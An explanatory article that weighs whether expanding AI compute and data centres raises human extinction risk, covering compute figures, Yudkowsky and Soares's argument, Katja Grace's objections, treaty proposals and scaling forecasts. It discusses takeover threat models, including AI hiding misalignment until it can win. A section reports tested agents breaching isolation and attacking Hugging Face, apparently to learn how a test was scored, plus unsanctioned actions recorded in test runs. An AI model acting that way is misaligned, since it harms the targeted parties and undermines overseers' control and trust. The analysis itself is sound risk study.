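# Does expanding AI compute and data centres lead to human extinction? The arguments for and against

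## Computing power, data centres and the steps to extinction

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised computer chips, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are filling ever larger data centres with them. Some writers on existential risk argue that this buildout makes human extinction more likely. They worry that more computing power will lead to AI systems that people cannot control, or will lead to them before anyone knows how to make them safe. Most do not think the buildings themselves are dangerous. Critics dispute each step of the argument, and some hold that building more would lower the risk. The question is narrower than whether AI is dangerous, because someone can think AI is very dangerous and still doubt that another data centre makes any difference.

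### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" is industry shorthand for computing power. It can mean either an amount of computation or the capacity to perform it. Engineers measure the amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication, and the capacity in operations per second or number of chips. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Because chips differ a good deal in speed, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

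An AI model needs compute for both training and inference. During training, chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the model until it has learned the patterns in that text. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a recent training run for a leading model takes about 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, this would take about 400 million years. Inference means running the finished model, and a single response takes around 10^14 operations. A training run therefore uses as many operations as a trillion responses, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users.

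A data centre can be used for both training and inference, and operators can divide it among several users and tasks. Training depends on how many chips can work on one model at the same time, so Epoch AI regards larger single sites as a help in training more capable models, though developers can also link several sites by fibre-optic cable. For inference, the total number of chips matters more than their location, because many copies of a model can answer separate requests in separate places. Both uses affect the risk, since training compute helps determine how capable the best model is, and inference compute limits how many copies of it can run and how long each can work on a problem.

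It is not entirely clear how companies divide their compute between training and inference. In Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), Hannah Ritchie judges that inference probably dominates AI's electricity use, because training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's xAI, took only about 0.2% of the electricity AI consumed worldwide in 2025. But this compares one company's final training run with all companies' total consumption, and final runs are a small part of development. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes that research in its estimates, which put OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and training and half inference. That split is for one company in one year, but it is a better comparison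 than Ritchie's.

### The size of the buildout

The world's stock of AI chips has passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. By its figures, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

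As of November 2026, the largest site by power is Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two could be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle by computing capacity. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. The difference between those rates is about what one would expect if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each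 year.

OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

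Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. According to Our World in Data, which uses figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 1.5% of world electricity. AI-focused sites used 155 TWh of that, or about 0.5% of world electricity. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 945 TWh for all data centres, including 465 TWh for AI. Ostrovsky, however, notes that on current trends AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so 100 gigawatts of capacity would consume about 530 to 700 TWh a year, more than the IEA projects for AI worldwide.

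### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader category, which Kasirzadeh (2024), following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as any outcome that brings either human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. If AI systems permanently held all the power and a few million people lived on under them, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom concerns the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines killed everyone and built their own civilisation, humanity would be extinct, but intelligent life from Earth would not.

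Writers often switch between existential catastrophe and extinction, sometimes openly. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses "xrisk" as shorthand that also covers events that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave survivors, because such events could set off wars or ecological collapse that kill the rest. His conclusions therefore cannot be applied unchanged to extinction. Since extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, its probability cannot be higher than that of existential catastrophe and may be much lower. A 10% estimate for existential catastrophe means only that the chance of extinction is somewhere between 0 and 10%.

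### The five steps

The main argument from data centres to extinction runs as follows:

1. More compute gives more capable AI.
2. Capability keeps rising until it reaches superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.
3. Such systems are misaligned, which means that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, or else people misuse them.
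4. The systems take over: they gain power that humans can no longer take back.
5. Everyone dies.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps than for the link between compute and capability, where there are at least measurements. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows that the leading machines have kept pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats capability as the result of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less compute a given level of capability requires. On one simple measure, better methods cut the compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026. Capability could therefore keep rising for a while even if nobody installed another chip. How long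 is uncertain, because better methods have historically depended on growing compute.

The claim that AI will become superintelligent is much stronger than the claim that it will keep improving. Many who expect superintelligence think that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, so that progress accelerates without further growth in compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the present figure at around 9% and think it has been increasing. The calculation is rough, as they admit. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee superintelligence, since a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold back progress.

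The case for misalignment and takeover rests more on argument than on measurement. Kasirzadeh traces the usual version to two theses of Bostrom's. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals call for similar means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for paperclips. If the theses are right, an AI could be dangerous without any malice, but they don't establish how likely developers are to build such an AI.

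People could misuse AI to cause mass death without an AI takeover. Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads as fast as measles and kills as reliably as Ebola. Because the system would be doing what its user asked, Nielsen doubts that aligning individual systems would remove the danger. But even a virus that killed 99% of the world's people would not cause extinction by itself, since some 80 million would survive. Similarly, an AI that seized all power would not necessarily kill everyone.

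Kasirzadeh also describes a slower route, in which smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse of civilisation. This route does not require superintelligence, but showing that the collapse would lead to human extinction requires a further argument.

Two other chains of events skip some of the five steps. In one, data centres and their power plants take up so much land and energy, or give off so much heat, that people can no longer live alongside them. In the other, states go to war over data centres, which could in principle kill everyone even if no AI system ever sought power.

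### What it would mean for the buildout to cause extinction

Suppose that all five steps hold. It still would not follow that the buildout causes extinction, because the same thing might have happened without it. To say that there is a causal link is to say something about a difference, the counterfactual effect:

counterfactual effect = P(extinction with the buildout) − P(extinction without the buildout)

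Here P stands for probability. The buildout raises the risk if the result is positive and lowers it if the result is negative. The total risk alone does not show the buildout's effect. If the risk is 40% with or without the buildout, the counterfactual effect is zero, and stopping construction would not reduce the risk. If the risk is 2% with the buildout and 1% without it, the total risk is far lower, but the buildout has doubled it.

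An estimate of how much the buildout adds to extinction risk is nearly useless without a stated period, because the buildout can change when a risk arrives without changing its probability. In another invented example, superintelligence arrives in 2030 with the buildout, while slower progress without it delays the same system until 2033. In either case the system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Over the whole future, the buildout adds 5 − 5 = 0 percentage points of risk. If only extinctions before the end of 2031 are counted, it adds 5 − 0 = 5 percentage points.

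The result changes if something happens during the three years that bears on the risk. All the figures in this table are invented:

| What happens in the three extra years | Risk with the buildout | Risk without it | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the risk | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Researchers find ways to make the systems safer | 5% | 3% | +2 points |
| Less careful developers catch up | 5% | 6% | −1 point |

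Even if the delay doesn't change the probability of extinction, it has value because everyone gets three more years of life in the cases that end badly. This is a reason to care about the timing, but it isn't evidence that the buildout makes extinction more likely.

The buildout's effect on extinction risk may also depend on what "without the buildout" means. It could mean that nobody builds another data centre, that one country stops while others continue, or that companies install the same chips a few years later. It cannot mean a world without AI chips, since millions are already running. If a ban in one place only moves a data centre abroad, global compute doesn't change, and the effect on the risk is close to zero unless the risk depends on who controls the chips.

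## The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill every human. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI began with technical research on AI safety and turned towards policy and public communication from 2023, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The book has three parts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*: the basic case that AI is dangerous, a fictional disaster scenario, and a discussion of what to do.

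Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They don't claim that someone is certain to build it, and they wrote the book partly to prevent anyone from doing so. More data centres matter to their argument mainly because they could make superintelligence more likely or make it arrive sooner.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that present methods can reach superintelligence. Many people disagree with this claim. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thinks that most people who are less frightened than Yudkowsky don't really believe that anyone can or will build superintelligence, and have no firm belief that it would turn out fine.

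Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that trained systems acquire aims that nobody chose. Developers choose the data, the training method and a way of scoring the results, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the scores improve. *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement, describes such systems as "grown" rather than crafted. Developers can see all of these numbers, but nobody knows how to work out the model's aims from them. Many different aims could produce the same good scores in training, so a model may have acquired one its developers did not intend.

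On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says the book explains this with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which is the closest thing evolution has to a training target. But people ended up wanting food, sex and company, and they used contraception once they had the technology. Someone who knew only the target would have had trouble predicting that.

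The next premise is that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on the book's website, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition makes the premise automatically true, but it also makes it harder to show that present methods can produce a superintelligence.

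Finally, the system's aims must leave no room for people. Soares says in the interview that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, much as the animals in a valley die when engineers flood it for a reservoir. In the book's scenario, the machines' growing industry overheats the planet. This premise is separate from the claim that nobody chose the aims, because an AI could have a strange, unintended aim that it can satisfy with one modest computer, and it would then have little reason to interfere with people.

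### Which premises the buildout affects

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in the form that engineers use for safety cases. The paper tests a method for showing whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding, with the book as an especially hard example. In the paper's reading, which it describes as simplified, the book's claim rests on four subclaims that must all be true. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the most plausible way for new data centres to affect each subclaim.

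| Subclaim | What it includes | How the buildout could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Capability rises with compute and data, and no barrier stops present methods short of superintelligence | Directly, through larger training runs and more experiments |
| Unaligned | Nobody can specify or inspect trained goals, most goals lead to power-seeking, and indifference is enough to kill people | Only by leaving less time for safety research |
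| Overpowers | The system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes containment | By letting more copies of the system run |
| Irreversible | Humanity gets no second try, and misalignment stays hidden until control is lost | By leaving less time to notice a problem |

The link between compute and capability is therefore a separate premise, and the one the case against data centres most depends on. Barrett and colleagues judge that the link has held well enough in the past but may not hold all the way to superintelligence. That doubt must be taken into account in any forecast of slower compute growth. If the link fails, extra chips would do little to bring superintelligence closer, although somebody might still build it by another method.

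The argument needs all four subclaims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is high, but well short of the certainty in the title. It is also only a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, which could be true even if a subclaim is false. The neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes roughly this view. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of reviews, he agrees with about 90% of the book and disputes some steps of the reasoning, but considers the conclusions overdetermined, meaning that several separate arguments lead to them.

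Barrett and colleagues also give the conclusion as "civilisational catastrophe", which is weaker than extinction. The book's title depends on the stronger claim that an indifferent system's activities would kill everyone, including people who live far from anything it needs.

The buildout's effect can be estimated from the conditional form of the claim:

P(extinction from superintelligence) = P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies, given that someone builds it)

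New data centres mostly affect the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the buildout raises this chance from 40% to 60% over the next twenty years. If a superintelligence, once built, has a 95% chance of causing human extinction, the buildout adds 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 percentage points, to the risk of extinction over that period. If that chance is 5%, the buildout adds one point. The danger added by the data centres therefore depends largely on how likely a superintelligence is to have lethal aims.

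### The evidence for misalignment

There is experimental evidence that trained systems can learn the wrong goal. Barrett and colleagues cite work by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program learns to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the end. The program could still play the game well, but it had learned to reach the end of the level, when the researchers had meant it to get the coin. Barrett and colleagues note that people dispute how far such results apply to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

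They also assess whether several of the book's simplifying assumptions are close enough to the truth to be useful. They accept that people should treat current systems as having goals that nobody can fully list or inspect. They also accept that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks, should be treated as power-seeking, because power helps with almost any task, and that a powerful misaligned system would hide its misalignment until it was confident of winning. These verdicts should not carry much weight, because they come from a small team trying out a method and each has only a few sentences of support.

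A larger difficulty is that nobody can test the superintelligence the book describes. Barrett and colleagues sort safety arguments by what reviewers can check. Engineers can test a machine that already exists, and they can assess a new design of a familiar kind using its predecessors and established theory. The book's superintelligence has neither predecessors nor a mature theory, so reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning. This makes extreme confidence in either direction hard to justify, but it is no reason to dismiss the argument, since any unprecedented danger would be equally hard to check.

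### Katja Grace's counterarguments

The most useful list of objections to this sort of reasoning predates the book. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and she takes the risk seriously. She warned that some of the gaps might be fillable.

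Several of Grace's objections concern what it means for a system to have a goal. The standard argument works best for a utility maximiser, a system that assigns a value to every possible outcome and always takes the action it expects to produce the most value. Such a system has some reason to seek control over nearly everything, since nearly everything could help. But Grace points out that a system can tend towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a more sophisticated one might also open and shut the windows. Only a very extreme thermostat would buy companies and build a mining empire to get the temperature exactly right. She thinks there may be many useful systems nearer the mild end, including some that run on a huge collection of learned reflexes and never look for surprising new ways to reach their goals.

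Grace disputes the argument that companies will make AI extremely single-minded because such systems get more done. If these systems tend to wreck things whenever their goals are slightly off, she argues, customers won't want them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She is also unconvinced by "coherence arguments", which say that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to tidy them up and so becomes more like a maximiser over time. Imagine a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular.

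One reply is that AI has become more goal-directed since Grace wrote in 2022. She imagined that demand might stay mostly with systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps, and Barrett and colleagues expect a growing number of firms to consider using them. This makes her more reassuring scenario look less likely. But her distinction still holds, because a coding agent that works for hours on a task has a goal in the everyday sense and may still have no tendency to seize resources once the task is done. The reply based on reinforcement learning is stronger, because rewarding success on many different tasks could teach a system that power is generally useful. The argument doesn't establish how strong that lesson is compared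 with everything else the system learns, which is an empirical question.

Grace also argues that an AI's values can differ from ours without being fatal. People's values differ too, even after long reflection, and most of us don't think a future shaped by someone else's values would be as bad as extinction. So some range of values around our own must be acceptable, and the question is whether training produces values within that range. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human value is "fragile", because if a single component is left out, such as our dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standards might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that leaving out a whole component is the wrong sort of error to worry about. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out. If AI learns values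 as well as it learns faces, the errors might be small.

The comparison with faces is imperfect because an image generator imitates typical examples, whereas a powerful agent would search for the outcomes that score highest by its own standards. Those outcomes may be nothing like the examples it learned from, and a small error in the standards can matter a great deal. Grace herself mentions a more serious problem, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything, however well it imitates the intended ones. She thinks an AI's values may well differ only slightly from the intended ones if developers can avoid producing such a system, but nobody has shown that they can.

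Even a system with bad values might have no reason to take over. Grace notes that long-term control is attractive only to something with long-term goals. A player who wants to win the current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources for better chess. World domination would also be an absurdly inefficient way for Grace to pursue her own goals, such as finding good romance. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that takeover would be much easier for a superintelligence than for her. Grace anticipates this reply, but asks how much easier it would be. Takeover would have to go from a laughable waste of effort to the best available plan for a wide range of goals.

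Her comparison with corporations is meant to show that the argument for AI risk proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things no individual can, so by the standard reasoning they should have destroyed the world. If they haven't because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or single-minded enough, then anyone arguing for AI risk should say so and show that AI is different. This objection works well against loose versions of the argument but less well against the book, because a superintelligence, unlike a corporation, wouldn't need human staff.

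One of Grace's objections is that whether AI systems could take over depends partly on how much thinking they do in total, and how much of it goes towards taking over. Systems that were together only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't do it, while systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could. Grace presumes that if people keep building hardware, AI will eventually do most of the world's cognitive work, but she thinks a long period with only a little advanced AI would give people experience in dealing with its attempts to gain power. On this view, data centres matter even after somebody has trained a superhuman model, because they determine how many copies can run.

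Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Her conclusion still seems about right for the misalignment premise. Her objections show that the argument depends on quantities nobody has measured for a superintelligence, such as how single-mindedly it would pursue its goals and how far its values would lie from ours. They don't show that advanced AI would be safe.

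### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

Some more recent evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR said the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

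The incident supports part of the misalignment premise. Hundreds of agents worked together to attack a real company, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. It also suggests that an agent can cause harm without grand ambitions, which makes Grace's point about short-term goals less reassuring. But on METR's reading, the agents' purpose was tied to the test they were taking. The attack is not evidence that they had aims that would have outlasted the test, or that they were trying to gain control over people.

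The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, which makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event. The figure can't be taken as a rate for everyday use, because the tasks and safeguards differ, and an unsanctioned action is much less serious than an attempted takeover.

Both cases also bear on the claim that humanity would get no usable warning, because people noticed what the systems had done and investigated it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these systems were too weak to hide their behaviour, or had no reason to, and that a superintelligence would be better at hiding it. This may be true, but it means that visible misbehaviour counts as evidence of misalignment while good behaviour does not count as evidence against it, which makes that version of the premise hard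 to test.

### From the argument to a treaty

Yudkowsky reached his policy conclusion two years before the book appeared. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He replied in *Time* magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, and to lower the cap over the years as training methods become more efficient.

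The book's draft treaty is more detailed and in some ways milder. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as an illustration by people who are not experts in international law, and its numbers as best guesses. An international agency would apply these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Developers report the run beforehand, and the agency may monitor, pause or refuse it |
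| Above 10^24 operations | Ban, unless the agency's council grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Ban, with the same possibility of exceptions |

These limits are far below current practice. Training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap. By 2025 about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had used more than 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a fuller proposal. That proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), keeps the same thresholds but begins with an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would join later.

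To enforce the limits, governments would have to place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. In their notes on *Article V*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they chose this number. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The time they would need to reach the cap is

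10^24 operations ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 operations per second) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

A small hidden cluster could reach the lower reporting threshold in a week, while a run of 10^26 operations would take it 200 years. It could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would struggle to train anything near the present frontier. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that enforcement gets harder as clusters get smaller. They say that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

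The treaty mainly targets chips because they are easier to control than ideas or software, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories. According to the notes on *Article VI*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres also need buildings and power supplies that are visible to satellites.

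But a treaty that limited only chips would weaken as training methods improved. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If the compute needed to match a frontier model fell as much over the next seven years, a run at the cap of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 7 × 10^26 today, which is more than a typical leading run now uses. GPT-2 is a small, old model and the trend may not carry over, but the example shows why Yudkowsky wanted a falling cap in 2023 and why the draft treaty also restricts research. Under *Article VIII*, governments would control or ban research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, training across scattered computers, and kinds of AI other than machine learning.

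Such a ban would be much harder to police than a register of chips. The draft treaty suggests interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organisations, and monitoring of where former AI researchers work and live. Its notes mention that David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, estimated there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge budget to develop a leading model. A group that small could be monitored, if the estimate is right, but surely many more people could find a useful improvement to an algorithm than Amazon would put in charge of a giant training run.

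The treaty would not ban data centres. Existing sites could stay open under private ownership and keep running older models, as long as inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. Factories could keep making chips if the agency tracked them. Inspectors would switch off hardware only where they couldn't rule out forbidden uses. These terms fit the book's argument because Yudkowsky and Soares fear the creation of more capable systems, and running an old model does not create one. The treaty would still remove much of the reason to build more data centres, since research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

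Enforcement could itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 essay that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. The draft treaty also permits military action, as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. Readers who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed sharply about this. One argued that the policy makes sense if the chance of doom is above 99%, as Yudkowsky believes, but is insane if the chance is below 20%. Another pointed out that Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that neither target belonged to a nuclear power. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risk of war as low in a world that has agreed to halt, but this doesn't address the harder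 problem of countries that refuse to join the agreement.

Barrett and colleagues point out that even if the book's argument is right, the case for the treaty needs two more claims, which the book defends much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. They also mention that a halt would delay benefits such as a cure for cancer or fusion power by many years. Someone who thinks the danger is nearly certain will accept those delays easily, but someone closer to Grace's position has to weigh them against the risk.

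The argument gives little support to a modest slowdown. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superintelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. If he is right, delaying superintelligence by three years would leave at least 27 years of that work undone, and everyone would die three years later than they otherwise would have. The delay would still be worthwhile for the extra years of life, and it might give governments time to negotiate a stronger policy. But on the book's premises, building data centres more slowly would reduce the probability of extinction only if it led to a halt lasting decades, or if safety research turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky expects.

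## A forecast of what slower compute growth would do to AI capabilities

The case against data centres depends on the link between compute and capability. To measure that link, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how much later AI systems would become able to complete long tasks if compute grew more slowly. By their estimate, slower compute growth could delay some abilities by years. The delay would be much shorter if progress comes mainly from better methods.

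### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how far off the predictions are. When developers strike a good balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, the loss falls roughly as a power of the training compute, according to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026). Researchers call this a scaling law. One common way to write it is

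L = L₀ + a × C^(−k)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and k are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts L₀ at 1.9 in its experiments. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.3 and k is 0.15, both invented figures. More compute could then remove at most 0.4 of the loss. Ten times more compute multiplies that 0.4 by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, which leaves 0.28 and lowers the loss to 2.18. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next word, e^(−L), rises from about 10% to about 11%. Another tenfold increase in compute would raise it to about 12%.

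Models that predict text better have also tended to be better at things like mathematics and programming, so lower prediction error matters even though it isn't a dangerous ability in itself. Nobody can tell from the formula which skills will improve or when. Small gains in reliability can also make a large difference to long tasks. Raising a system's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from about 11% to 60%.

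Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test made up of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Ten times as much training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69% with ten times the compute, and one that scored 90% would be expected to score 95%.

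Compute explained only 32% of the differences among all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to it. The 80 to 90% figure is probably too high as a guide to recent progress, because it comes from comparing Llama 2 70B, a fairly small model from 2023, with GPT-4.5, a very large one from 2025 that used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year for the largest models' training compute. At that rate, compute would have risen only about 13-fold over the same period.

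### The link between compute and time horizons

METR's time horizon is a better guide than exam questions to whether an AI system can carry out a long project. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate, and asked what would happen to the horizon if that growth slowed.

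They start by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by a number, A, that stands for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the compute. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

speed of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β and λ are positive constants. β reflects how much harder good ideas become to find as the field advances, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast, the bottom of this fraction outpaces the top and growth slows, while the reverse happens if A grows too slowly. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

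If companies also keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two assumptions give

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

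Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454. If nobody improved the algorithms, ten times more training compute would then multiply the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that figure, ten times more compute for both training and experiments would eventually multiply the horizon by about 7.7. On a logarithmic scale, just over half of this effect comes from the extra training compute, and the rest comes from the better algorithms that researchers find with the extra experiment compute.

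To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each has several sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods, so the algorithms hardly vary within a family. The percentage gain from extra compute was similar across both families and over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation, after allowing for different starting points. This fits the theory, but they don't treat it as decisive, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models.

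### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this forecast, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. The seven-year delay given in the paper's abstract is for the same tasks at 80% reliability.

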